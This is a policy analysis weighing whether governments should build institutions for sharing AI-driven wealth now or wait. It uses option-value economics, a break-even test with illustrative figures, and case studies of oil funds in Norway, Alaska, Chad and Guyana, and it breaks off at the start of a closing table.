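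In a more demanding test, CSAIP, an advocacy group that works on sharing the gains from AI, tested 79 policies on 56,000 respondents, showing them the arguments on both sides before asking their views. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the policies still had more supporters than opponents. Labour-market policies did much better than taxes, income support or public ownership. The technology think tank ITIF, in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), dismissed an earlier AI survey by the same pollster, Blue Rose Research, as a Democratic Party messaging document. But a bias towards the Democrats would not obviously explain why respondents preferred retraining to public ownership.

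Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* similarly reports that Americans prefer a government jobs guarantee to a universal basic income. The most popular policies all depend on there being jobs to train for or guarantee. Transformative AI would make those policies the least useful, so today's polls may overstate support for the institutions that would matter most.

### How to tell reform from talk

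Proposals are easy to make, so their growing number is weak evidence that one will pass. A company signing away a fixed percentage of its shares would be better evidence than another company describing a fund. A bill with Republican sponsors would also be better evidence, as would a politician losing office for opposing one. Newsom's proposal for a national billionaire tax will be stronger evidence if he puts political effort into a bill than it is while he is considering a run for president.

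Voters have already turned hostility to AI into law by restricting data centres. On election day in November, 43 cities voted for restrictions, according to NDTV Profit, and two-thirds of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. These votes decide where companies may build but don't give anybody a share of the profits, and a town that bars a data centre gives up the tax the centre would have paid.

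The rules of Congress also help distinguish proposals that could pass from those that people merely discuss. Leading the Future's spokesman points out that AI regulation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Tax changes can pass with a simple majority through a special budget procedure, as the 2025 tax law did. That procedure excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is only incidental, so a higher tax on AI companies could pass more easily than a public fund with voting rights. If sponsors have redesigned a proposal to fit the procedure, they are probably serious about passing it.

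None of this tests whether people lose leverage as AI replaces them, because AI has not yet replaced most of them. The record since 2020 shows that public interest and owners' spending can rise together while workers remain necessary. Huang and Manning's view would gain support if the kinds of strikes that used to succeed began to fail, or if governments drew a fast-growing share of their revenue from a few AI companies and spent less on everyone else. Trammell and Patel's view would look much stronger if wages' share of income fell for several years and legislatures responded with new taxes on capital.

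## How to weigh the cost of waiting against the value of learning more

A government that expects redistribution to become harder may still be right to wait if it will learn in the meantime which institution to build. Economists studying forests and pollution worked out how to value that chance to learn, and their method applies to AI with some changes.

### What a delay is worth

Option value is the worth of delaying a commitment that is hard to undo. The idea owes much to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which is about land that cannot be restored once it is developed.

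Suppose a forest would be worth 100 as farmland. Left standing, it has a 40 per cent chance of being worth 200, perhaps because it contains a valuable plant, and a 60 per cent chance of being worth 20. That averages 92, so clearing it looks better than keeping it. But suppose a few years of study would show which value is right, and waiting costs 10 in lost harvests if the owner clears the land in the end. An owner who waits keeps the forest if it is worth 200 and otherwise clears it for 90. That averages 134, which is 34 more than clearing at once.

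The whole gain comes from acting on what the study finds. If it found nothing, the owner who waited would end up with 92 at best. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* says that delay has this value only if more time can resolve the ignorance. Anyone who wants to postpone AI redistribution therefore has to show that the next few years will reveal something useful, such as which companies keep the profits, before people need the money.

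Few researchers have measured the size of option value, and their results vary. The OECD describes work by Bulte and colleagues (2002) on Costa Rican forests, where option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. People implicitly wanted compensation for deciding at once instead of after another year of learning, and it came to more than 75 per cent of the average amount they would pay for the cleanup.

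Hanemann points out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whatever anyone decides. That is true of some of what a government needs to know about AI. It can watch companies to see which ones profit, but it cannot learn how many poor households a new payment system misses until it tries to pay them. So a government that waits will learn more about what to tax than about how to deliver payments.

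### When delay also does permanent harm

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, argues that society cannot recover the money it spends on a policy, which favours waiting, but may also be unable to repair the damage done while it waits, which favours acting early.

Pindyck's example is a policy that costs $2 billion and permanently ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year of a pollutant that lingers in the environment. Each ton there does $20 of damage a year, a figure that changes unpredictably by about 20 per cent in a typical year. Adopting the policy now would prevent damage with an expected value of $2.5 billion, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. Being able to choose when to adopt it is worth more, $0.78 billion, so society should wait, even though a conventional analysis would favor adopting it at once. Society should act only when the damage reaches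 $32 a ton, twice the conventional threshold of $16. If the damage were twice as unpredictable, the threshold would be about $60.

The threshold is lower when the harm lasts longer. In the example, 2 per cent of the pollutant breaks down each year. If none of it did, the threshold would fall from $32 to about $21.

For AI, the $2 billion corresponds to the money and political effort needed to create an institution, and the pollutant corresponds to whatever delay makes permanent, such as the loss of a majority in favor of the law. Uncertainty alone doesn't settle whether a government should act or wait. Pindyck reports that the economist Charles Kolstad found the effect of uncertainty on early emissions ambiguous once a policy's costs were at least partly unrecoverable. The threshold in the example rises so steeply partly because the choice is all or nothing. When regulators can cut emissions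 in steps, uncertainty makes the first cut smaller.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a similar problem in 1980. Early on, society can still control a technology but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One of his examples was the car, whose design would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution.

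According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply, not simply to act early. When nobody can tell in advance what a correction will cost, he recommended options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones, even if this lost some economies of scale. Applied to redistribution, his advice favours a tax that a legislature can repeal in one session over a fund whose rules are in the constitution.

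Late regulation has worked better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. Estimated deaths from coal-fired electricity in the United States fell from 23,600 a year in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 after the government tightened its rules. Regulators usually lose the early fights and win later ones, because the harm becomes obvious as an industry grows and the remedies get cheaper. Waiting works only if the damage does not become irreversible or cause a sudden collapse in the meantime.

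The article finds that governments do best when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way. They do worse when the technology is broad and loosely defined, or when the harm depends on how people respond. AI redistribution is a mixed case. Tax offices already know how to tax profits, shares and spending, but AI is a very broad technology, and its owners will respond to any tax on it.

### Why one mechanism may not fit

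The strongest case against committing early concerns the choice of mechanism. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* models three scenarios for an economy that needs both physical capital, such as machines, robots and chips, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. Physical capital and thinking cannot easily replace each other, so whichever is scarce earns most of the income.

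| Scenario | What becomes scarce | Who ends up with the income | Token tax in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool that people use | Human thinking | Workers and owners of physical capital, after a brief rise for AI owners | Irrelevant |
| AI does some essential tasks alone | People for the remaining tasks | Workers and owners of physical capital, after a larger and longer rise for AI owners | Irrelevant |
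| AI does every essential task | Chips, robots and other physical capital | Almost entirely owners of physical capital, possibly after a surge for AI owners | Irrelevant |

At first, taxing tokens and sharing out the money can reduce inequality by more than a tax on capital would, because ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. Then software stops being scarce, because a company can copy a model onto any suitable chip. Suppose software and hardware each earn half of the income, and software then becomes nine times as plentiful relative to hardware. In a simple version of the paper's formula, with equal weights on the two and an elasticity of substitution of one half, software's share of income falls to 10 per cent. As that share falls, the tax raises less revenue relative to output.

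Universal basic capital and a universal basic income paid for by taxes on capital last in all three scenarios. If the economy grew by 20 per cent a year, a payment fixed in money that started at a fifth of average income would fall to about 3 per cent of it after ten years. A legislature can easily correct this by linking the payment to capital income, although owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for a link that makes the payment grow more slowly.

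The result on token taxes depends on two simplifications. The paper leaves out market power and assumes that income roughly follows what each input contributes, but a company with a much better model than its rivals could go on charging more for it. The paper also treats income from software and income from hardware as separate. A token tax on a customer's whole bill would also reach the part that pays for chips, so it could raise money for longer than the paper implies.

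The profits may also go somewhere other than the AI companies, a possibility that Leicht and Ball consider. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) argues that cheap models will pass most of the gains to the firms that use AI and then, through lower prices, to their customers. Graylin compares AI companies with Cisco, which sold the equipment that ran the internet. Cisco was worth about $555 billion in March 2000 and then lost more than 86 per cent of its value, even though its revenue kept growing. The shares did not regain their peak until December 2025, so a public fund that was right about the internet but bought Cisco at the top would have waited more than 25 years to break even.

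Graylin's evidence for who gains from AI is a study of 51 business deployments, in which the most successful way of organising the work raised productivity by a median of 71 per cent. The study shows that users gain, but sellers may gain too, because users pay for the models. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November expect large profits, but Cisco's investors had similar expectations during the dot-com boom, and many lost money.

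Graylin nevertheless supports a surcharge on tokens, for a different reason. When one company replaces its workers, those workers spend less at other companies, and the surcharge would make the first company pay for some of that harm. A surcharge meant to slow job losses can succeed while raising little money, so whether an early tax turns out to be right depends partly on the government's goal.

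Economists disagree about the payments as well as the taxes. Weinzierl doubts that a universal basic income would help societies cope with the loss of work. He suggests subsidizing currently unpaid work that people find meaningful and investing public money in new fields such as space. A payment system built only to send everyone the same sum would need changes to support these policies.

Israel's finance ministry has advised against a special tax on robots, AI agents or computing. In September 2026 the news site ynet reported that the ministry's chief economist, Shmuel Abramson, had found such a tax would do far more harm than good, partly by discouraging new Israeli companies. His team would rather raise taxes on things other than work, such as consumption and vacant land, and cooperate with other countries to keep profits from moving abroad.

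These taxes would still raise money if AI profits ended up in the United States, as the team fears. For a small country that does not own the leading models, that makes them a safer early choice than a token tax. The advice is preliminary and may not suit the American government, which can tax the companies' profits at home. The team plans to report again within months.

### How long there is to learn

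Forecasts of when AI will transform the economy differ by more than a decade. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, AI more capable than any human expert, in 2027, while another researcher, Ege Erdil, gives 2040 as his median date for the full automation of work (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed them, expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

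A larger panel expects a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when a commercial AI system would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median date among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, was 2047.

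AI may progress faster than the panel expects. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, succeeding 80 per cent of the time. In May, before the survey had closed, a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. But the panel's milestone leaves out physical work, so full automation could come later than the milestone.

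Governments may also get better advice by waiting, some of it from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 58 per cent of experts expect AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next twenty years, compared with 37 per cent of the public. Waiting for better advice helps only if the advice improves well before the economy changes. If both happen at the same time, governments will learn which institutions to build only when people already need them.

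### A test for building now

A simple test puts these considerations together. Build an institution now if

K + q(1 − f)R < q(KM + L)

The left side is the expected cost of building now. The government pays K for certain. If people need the institution, which has probability q, there is a 1 − f chance that the design is wrong and the government must replace it at a cost of R. The right side is the expected cost of waiting. The government pays only if people need the institution, but it then pays M times K, and people lose L while they wait. Lock-in and the public's loss of bargaining power both raise M.

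The figures below are invented. One column describes a complete mechanism, such as a token tax with its own fund, and the other describes a part that would fit most designs, such as a register of who should receive payments.

| | Complete mechanism | Part that fits most designs |
|---|---|---|
| K, cost of building now | 10 | 3 |
| q, chance that people need it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f, chance that the design fits | 0.4 | 0.9 |
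| R, cost of replacing a bad design | 20 | 3 |
| L, loss while people wait | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost of building now | 16 | 3.15 |
| Expected cost of waiting | 5M | 1.5M |
| Break-even M | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Building the complete mechanism now is cheaper only if delay would more than triple its cost, but the part that fits most designs is worth building now if delay would slightly more than double its cost.

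The break-even M equals 1/q + (1 − f)R/K − L/K, which for the complete mechanism is 2 + 1.2 − 0 = 3.2. The 2 comes from the even chance that nobody will need the institution, and the 1.2 comes from the risk of a wrong design. A flexible design removes nearly all of the 1.2 but doesn't change the 2.

Harm while people wait can change the answer. If L is 10 in the first column, the break-even M falls from 3.2 to 2.2. If L is more than 22, the government should build now even if delay does not raise the cost. L should include only harm such as evictions and untreated illness. Missed payments are not themselves a loss to society, because taxpayers keep that money.

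### How forecasts change the answer

The forecasts matter mainly because they affect q, the chance that people will need the institution by about 2040. The expert panel's answers imply about a 20 per cent chance that its milestone arrives by 2039 (80 per cent of 25 per cent). Erdil's median implies an even chance of full automation by 2040, and a reader who agrees with Patel might put that chance at 90 per cent. The table uses each figure as q and keeps everything else the same.

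| Chance that people need it by about 2040 | Break-even M, complete mechanism | Break-even M, part that fits most designs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The chance that the institution will be needed could differ from the chance that transformative AI arrives. Partial automation might put millions of people out of work long before transformative AI, or wages might hold up after it arrives.

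An early arrival date raises q, but it also leaves less time for costs to grow. Suppose the cost of the institution rises 10 per cent a year faster than interest. If the need arises in 2030, after four years, M is about 1.5, which is enough to justify the flexible part at a 90 per cent chance of need, but not the complete mechanism. If the need arises in 2040, M is about 3.8, which is enough to justify either one at a 50 per cent chance.

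A government can also reconsider every year instead of waiting for the need to appear. Suppose waiting another year would raise the chance of choosing the right complete mechanism from 40 to 50 per cent, and raise the mechanism's cost from 10 to 11. If a wrong choice adds another 10, the expected cost is 16 either way. Waiting is better if the new evidence would raise the chance above 50 per cent, or if it might show that nobody will need the institution.

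Perfect knowledge of the right design would save only 0.15 on the flexible part, less than the 0.3 that a 10 per cent rise in cost would add. So a government would need some other reason to delay that part, such as real doubt about whether people will need it.

### Where the test can mislead

The test assumes that a government which waits will choose the right design. In practice it will still make mistakes, so the formula overstates the case for waiting. But it also assumes that replacing a bad design costs the same however late the government does it, which biases the result towards building early. A replacement is itself a late reform, so delay may multiply its cost too.

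If replacing the complete mechanism costs 20M instead of 20, building it now is never worthwhile, however large M becomes. A 60 per cent chance of paying 20M has an expected cost of 12M, which is more than paying 10M once. For the flexible part, the same change raises the break-even M only from 2.1 to 2.2.

Whether delay makes an early institution harder to replace depends on what the institution creates. It may create an office, a legal power and a list of recipients that the next design can use, which makes replacement easier. It may also create a group that defends the old design, as Leicht and Ball fear.

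Waiting could also make the institution impossible to pass, which is worse than any increase in cost. Suppose the chance of this is one in ten and the harm would be 200. The break-even M for the complete mechanism then falls from 3.2 to about 1.3. The economist Martin Weitzman argued about climate change that a small chance of catastrophe can justify strong action, and Resources applies his argument to AI. The argument's weakness here is that the answer depends on a number nobody can check. If the harm were 400 instead of 200, the test would favour building now at any M.

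M should also leave out what owners lose, because the public gains it. For society as a whole, M measures the growth in administration, lost investment and political effort. If administration makes up 4 of the initial cost of 10 and stays constant, and political effort makes up the other 6, that effort has to grow to almost five times its initial level before M reaches 3.2.

Nobody has measured most of these inputs. Governments can estimate the administrative part of K from existing programmes, and forecasters' predicted dates are relevant to q. There are no comparable estimates of f, because nobody has tested designs in an economy that does not exist yet. R and L depend on what the government builds and how quickly people lose their incomes. The least certain input may be the political part of M, which has no natural unit and which advocates of early action rely on most.

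## What happened where the rules were written before the money came

Several governments have faced a similar choice about oil, and their experience offers some evidence on the political disadvantages of delay. Years usually pass between finding oil and earning much from it. A government can write rules for the money during those years or leave them until later.

| Place | Oil found | Law on saving the revenue | Money arrived | What became of the law |
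|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1969 | 1990 | Production from 1971, first payment into the fund in 1996 | Still in force |
| Britain | About 1970 | None | Production from 1975 | The state spent the revenue through its ordinary budget |
| Alaska | 1968 | 1976 | Sale of drilling leases in 1969, pipeline oil from 1977 | The fund survives, but legislators stopped following the dividend formula in 2016 |
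| Chad | 1970s | 1999 | Production from 2003 | The government weakened it in 2006 |
| Guyana | 2015 | 2019 | Production from December 2019 | Parliament replaced it in December 2021 |

Chad and Guyana had laws for their oil money before production began, and both changed them within three years of first production. Norway passed its fund law nineteen years after production began, and its fund is now among the largest in the world. A fund law only decides what happens to money the state already receives, and Norway had settled its claim to the money long before it passed one, so these dates alone don't show that early rules are useless.

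### Norway and Britain

Norway's government claimed sovereignty over the continental shelf in the 1960s, before anyone had found oil there. The state licensed foreign companies to search but kept control, according to *The history* by Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's oil fund. Norway created a state oil company, Statoil, in 1972 and a special tax on oil profits in 1975. By then companies had already invested in Ekofisk, the country's first oil field, so the tax applied to existing plant, but companies went on investing.

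Norway took much longer to decide how to save. The finance ministry sent parliament a report on the uses of oil wealth in 1974. In 1983 a committee proposed a fund that would save the revenue and spend only the return after inflation. Parliament created the fund in 1990, but the budget had no surplus to put into it for several years. The finance minister made the first transfer, of almost 2 billion kroner, on 30 May 1996, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Government Pension Fund Global* (2021).

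At the end of 2025 the fund held about NOK 21,300 billion, almost four times Norway's yearly output and about NOK 3.8 million for each resident. Norwegian Petroleum's *Management of revenues* puts the state's net payments into the fund at NOK 5,420 billion and the investment returns at NOK 13,457 billion, with currency gains making up the rest. The fund has earned about 2.5 kroner for every krone the state put in. Norway earned no such returns on the revenue it spent in the 1970s and 1980s, so it gave up some returns by creating the fund late, although the spending had benefits of its own.

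The 1990 law also left much open. At first the manager invested the money like the central bank's currency reserves. The fund began buying shares in 1998, got ethical guidelines in 2004 and raised its target for shares from 40 to 60 per cent in 2007. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund's first 30 years* describes how the fund's purpose grew from cushioning the economy against swings in the oil price to saving for future generations. Under the present guideline, governments may over time spend only the expected real return, currently estimated at 3 per cent. That allows about NOK 640 billion a year, more than a tenth of Norway's output.

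Britain found large oil fields in the North Sea at about the same time and introduced its own special tax on oil profits in 1975. It put the revenue into the general budget instead of creating a fund. Both countries taxed the companies heavily, and they differed mainly in what they did with the money.

Britain, often cited as the country that wasted its chance, has about twelve times as many people as Norway. A fund exactly as large as Norway's would be worth about NOK 310,000 per British resident, compared with NOK 3.8 million per Norwegian resident. That would still be useful, but British politicians gave up much less per voter by spending the revenue than Norwegian politicians would have.

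### Alaska's two windfalls

Alaska received its first oil money before it had any rules for saving it. Companies announced the Prudhoe Bay discovery in 1968, and a year later the state auctioned drilling leases there for $900 million. In *Alaska, Inc*, from the Juneau public radio station KTOO, the lawyer Cliff Groh compares that sum with a yearly state budget of only about $100 million.

Some Alaskans wanted to save part or all of the $900 million. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Historical Timeline of the Fund and APFC*, the state instead spent it within a few years on construction and programmes such as student loans. If Alaska had invested the $900 million at 5 per cent and reinvested the returns, the money would now be worth about $14.5 billion. But Alaska had been a state for only ten years and needed roads and schools, so the spending was not a pure loss.

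The public was still angry. In an April 1975 letter to newspapers, quoted by the Alaskan policy forum Commonwealth North (2026), the legislator Terry Gardiner wrote that people all over the state were asking what had happened to the $900 million. In November 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment to create the Permanent Fund, with 75,588 votes in favor and 38,518 against. The pipeline from Prudhoe Bay opened the following year, so the amendment came after the first windfall but before a much larger one.

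The amendment puts at least 25 per cent of the state's oil royalties, lease payments and similar income into the fund. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations* explains that the legislature cannot spend the principal without another popular vote. The amendment left out oil taxes, another major source of income. Cole's *The Permanent Fund at 50* recounts that only one state senator voted to include them. Another senator, Jay Kerttula, thought the public's message was to save "it all except for us". Politicians found it easier to restrict their successors than themselves, even though voters still remembered a recent scandal.

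The first deposit, in February 1977, was $734,000. Legislators then argued for four years about whether the fund should invest for profit or act as a development bank. They chose investment in 1980 and added $900 million of surplus oil revenue, the same amount the state had spent after 1969. By April 2026 the fund was worth $89.3 billion.

### The fight over the dividend

The Permanent Fund is best known for paying residents a yearly dividend, but the 1976 amendment does not mention one. The legislature created the dividend in 1980 by ordinary law. Its first version paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, and the US Supreme Court struck it down. The state sent the first equal payments, $1,000 each, in 1982.

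The formula in the law takes 21 per cent of the fund's net income over the past five years and divides half of that among everyone eligible as dividends. If the fund earned $4 billion in each of five years, the dividends would come to $2.1 billion, or about $3,100 for each of 670,000 people.

Legislators followed the formula for more than thirty years. In 2016, with the state short of money, they approved $1.362 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and each person received $1,022. One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the constitution allowed the formula to pay out automatically. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, holding that the 1976 amendment reserves money going into the fund but not income coming out of it. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor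 can veto it.

The formula is still in the law, but legislators no longer have to follow it, and since 2020 they have approved larger dividends in election years, according to Chilkat Valley News. In 2018 they also began using the fund's earnings to pay for government services. Each year they can now spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value over several earlier years, and dividends compete with other spending for that money. The Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund dividend is $1,702* describes the size of the payment as a dominant issue in every legislative session since 2016.

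In 2026 the formula would have given each person about $3,650. Sabbatini reports in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget* that this would have cost $2.4 billion, compared with $674 million for a $1,000 dividend. Legislators settled on $1,000 and a separate $200 payment towards energy bills. The state began sending the payments in October, according to El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026).

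Alaska's dividend qualifies Pierson's argument that programmes survive because their beneficiaries defend them. Alaskans have kept some payment every year, and the fund's principal has survived for fifty years. But legislators cut the dividend to less than a third of the amount set by the formula, even though nearly every resident benefits from it. Residents also use the schools that the money could support, so they are divided about how hard to defend the dividend. A fund that had to pay for both a universal income and a government's running costs could face the same conflict.

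### Laws passed before the oil flowed

Chad's oil lies far from the sea, and the oil companies wanted the World Bank to support the pipeline that would carry it through Cameroon. The Bank made its help conditional on rules for how Chad would use the revenue. In 1999 Chad passed a law that set aside a tenth of its royalties and dividends for future generations and directed most of the rest to areas such as health, education and rural development.

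Chad's oil began to flow in 2003. In early 2006 the government abolished the fund for future generations and added security to the list of spending priorities. The World Bank suspended its lending and then negotiated a compromise, but Chad repaid the Bank ahead of schedule in 2008 and the arrangement ended. The Bank, which had insisted on the law, had the most influence before companies built the pipeline. Once Chad was earning oil money, it could afford to do without the Bank's loans.

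Guyana faced less outside pressure. After ExxonMobil announced an oil discovery in 2015, the government decided to create a fund by law "ahead of first oil", according to the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds' *Natural Resource Fund*. President David Granger signed the law on 23 January 2019, eleven months before production began.

The Government of Guyana's *Natural Resource Fund Act 2019* limited each year's withdrawals to the lower of two amounts: the most the government could spend without making the rest of the economy less competitive, and the most it could spend while keeping withdrawals steady and leaving a fair share for later generations. The finance minister decided the first amount after hearing from a committee and calculated the second. An oversight committee of 22 people, ten of them nominated by regional councils, would monitor the fund.

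The law was politically weak from the start. Granger's government had lost a no-confidence vote in December 2018, and its opponents said it then rushed the law through, according to the Guyana Chronicle's *New NRF legislation proposes cap on withdrawals*. Those opponents won power in 2020. On 29 December 2021 they passed a replacement without debate amid chaos in the National Assembly, and the president signed it the next day (Stabroek News, *Revisiting the provisions of the Natural Resource Fund Act 2021*, 2024). The new oversight committee has nine members.

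The 2021 law tied yearly withdrawals to the previous year's deposits but let the government take out the whole balance of just over $600 million in the first year, as Guyana's Department of Public Information explained in *Pressing development needs may require transparent, early withdrawals from oil fund*. Parliament loosened the rule again in February 2024. Under the current rule, set out in the Natural Resource Fund's *2024 NRF Annual Report* (2025), the government may withdraw all of the first $1 billion deposited in the previous year, 95 per cent of the second billion, 90 per cent of the third, 85 per cent of the fourth, 50 per cent of the fifth and 10 per cent of anything above that.

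| Deposits in the previous year | Most the government may withdraw | Share of deposits |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $4 billion | $3.7 billion | 93% |
| $6.5 billion | $4.35 billion | 67% |
| $10 billion | $4.7 billion | 47% |

The rule requires the government to save very little in a poor year and a good deal in a rich one. By March 2026 Guyana had received $9.28 billion and spent $6.06 billion of it, about 65 per cent (Chabrol, *Guyana's oil sector earns just over half a billion US dollars*, 2026). Then high oil prices and the companies' recovery of their costs sharply raised the state's share. The Rio Times' *Guyana Oil Fund Takes Record US$1.26B Month* (2026) reports that the fund took in $1.26 billion in October 2026 and ended the month with $6.45 billion. The finance ministry expects deposits of $6.5 billion for the year. If that forecast is right, the ceiling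 on withdrawals will rise from about $2.4 billion this year to $4.35 billion next year.

Loosening the rule may have been sensible. Kaieteur News (2019) reported that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) praised the original law but warned that strict limits could lead Guyana to borrow abroad while its savings grew. A poor country may also gain more from a road or a hospital than from a bank deposit in New York, where the fund kept its money in 2024. But Guyana has withdrawn more and also borrowed more. The government's deficit grew from 5.1 per cent of output in 2022 to 7.3 per cent in 2024, according to the IMF (2025). In *Guyana* (2025), IMF staff noted that the higher ceiling had allowed much more public construction, and they recommended closing the deficit gradually by 2031.

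The law that replaced Guyana's 2019 act describes the fund's purpose in the same words and still requires oil revenue to go straight into the fund. The government withdrew nothing until May 2022, so more than two years of oil income accumulated first. Guyana kept the fund but changed the limits on spending, much as Alaska kept its principal but abandoned its dividend formula. Chad kept less, because it abolished its savings fund.

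### Breaking up the electricity companies

American electricity shows what late reform can achieve after a crisis. Thomas Edison opened the first central power station in New York in 1882, and private companies then built networks in cities across the country. Many cities wanted to own their power supply. Samuel Insull, who ran a large group of utilities, argued in 1910 that the industry should accept state price regulation to prevent city ownership. Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) describes how holding companies, which own shares in other companies, later grew beyond the reach of state regulators.

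They did this by stacking companies in a pyramid. Suppose a utility has $256 million of capital, half of it raised by selling voting shares. A holding company can control it by buying half of those shares for $64 million. If each holding company raises its money in the same way, a second can control the first for $16 million, a third can control the second for $4 million, and an investor can control the third for $1 million. Small savers supply most of the rest. A modest fall in the utility's profits can wipe out the companies at the top, because every layer has to pay its lenders first.

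The biggest holding companies collapsed in the Depression. In 1935, 53 years after Edison's first station opened, Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which broke up the pyramids and put the industry under federal regulation. The owners, who had formed a national lobby in 1933, fought the law in court, and the Supreme Court did not uphold the power to break up the companies until 1946. But Congress was still able to change who controlled the long-lived power stations and wires, which kept working under their new owners.

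The delay still did harm. Small investors lost their savings, and much of rural America went without electricity for decades because private companies would not build there. Once the federal government stepped in, it connected nearly all rural homes within two decades.

An early commitment in electricity also proved costly. A 1978 law required utilities to buy power from independent producers at a price based on what it would cost the utilities to generate it themselves. Regulators calculated that price from forecasts of fuel costs that turned out too high, and customers paid inflated prices for years. Fixing payments in advance based on a forecast of AI profits could cause the same problem.

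### Institutions and resource wealth

The individual cases suggest that a country's existing institutions may matter more than the date of its fund law. Countries rich in natural resources have often grown more slowly than others, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) tested the role of institutions in this pattern in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, and they argue that it occurs only where institutions are weak.

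In their model, entrepreneurs choose between running businesses and grabbing a share of the resource income through influence or corruption. The quality of institutions is a number between 0 and 1, equal to what a producer gets from the resource income divided by what a grabber gets. If R is the resource income and P is the profit from production when everybody produces, then nobody grabs as long as the quality is at least

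R / (R + P)

An institutional quality of 0.5 is enough if resource income equals production profits, but the country needs 0.75 if resource income is three times production profits. Institutions that were good enough for a small windfall can therefore be too weak for a larger one.

To test this, Mehlum and colleagues compared average economic growth per person in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They measured resource wealth by the share of raw materials exports in national income in 1970. They measured the quality of institutions by averaging ratings of the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk that a government would break its contracts. They also controlled for each country's starting income, openness to trade and investment.

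"Institutions and the Resource Curse" estimated the effect of resource wealth on yearly growth as −14.34 + 15.40 times the quality of institutions, scored from 0 to 1. In a country with a score of 0.5, an extra 10 percentage points of resource exports as a share of GNP was associated with yearly growth about 0.66 percentage points lower. After 25 years, that country would be about 15 per cent poorer than it would otherwise have been. The harm disappeared at a score of 0.93, which only 15 of the 87 countries reached, including Norway.

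When Mehlum and colleagues left out African countries, the link between institutions and the resource curse weakened and was no longer statistically significant. Causation could also run the other way, since richer countries may build better institutions. Another study they cite tried to rule this out and found effects in the same direction, but some were no longer significant in a smaller sample.

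The study also measured growth, and a country can grow quickly while sharing very little. It did not record when governments wrote their revenue rules. It supports improving courts, tax offices and auditors before a windfall, but it cannot show that a fund law passed early works better than one passed late.

The case for writing rules early would be stronger if the windfall itself damaged institutions. The same three economists call this a double resource curse in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006). The evidence for it in their data was weak, since earlier work by Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner had found that resource wealth did little to worsen institutions.

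### What oil cannot show about AI

Countries that plan early differ from others in ways that also affect the outcome. Norway had honest officials and courts that companies trusted before it had a fund. In Mehlum and colleagues' comparison of 42 resource-rich countries, Norway was in the half with better institutions and Guyana in the half with worse ones. If the two had swapped laws, Norway might still have saved more. Chad's case is harder still to interpret, because its government accepted the rules to get a pipeline.

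Comparing Alaska with itself avoids part of this problem, because the state received two windfalls from the same oil field within ten years. It spent the first, which arrived without rules, in a few years, and it has kept the savings from the second, which had rules, for half a century. This is the best evidence in these cases that writing the rules first makes a difference. However, Alaskans voted for the rules because they had watched the first windfall disappear, and they might have rejected the same amendment in 1968.

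These governments also had a claim on oil that they do not have on AI. Norway controlled its seabed and Alaska owned the land at Prudhoe Bay, so companies had to pay for permission to drill. Private companies own AI models and chips from the beginning. A government that wants a share has to tax those companies, buy stock in them or take stock by law. Each of these needs a political majority, while a landlord can charge royalties without one.

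Norway could also tax late without losing its tax base, because no company could move the Ekofisk oil field to a country with lower taxes. AI companies can build their next data centre abroad, so a government that copied Norway's timing might find less left to tax.

The economy also still needed the work of Alaskans in 1976 and Americans in 1935. If AI replaces most workers and a country waits to act until it suffers a loss like Alaska's missing $900 million, its people may be just as angry but have much less power to turn that anger into law.

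## Which parts to build now and which to leave open

The break-even test favours building something early if it fits most designs, costs little to replace and becomes more expensive with delay. Very few complete institutions meet all three conditions, but a legislature can pass the parts of an institution separately, so it can apply the test to each one.

| Part | Serves several mechanisms? | Cost of reversing it | Does delay make it dearer? | Decision |
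|---|---|---|---|---|
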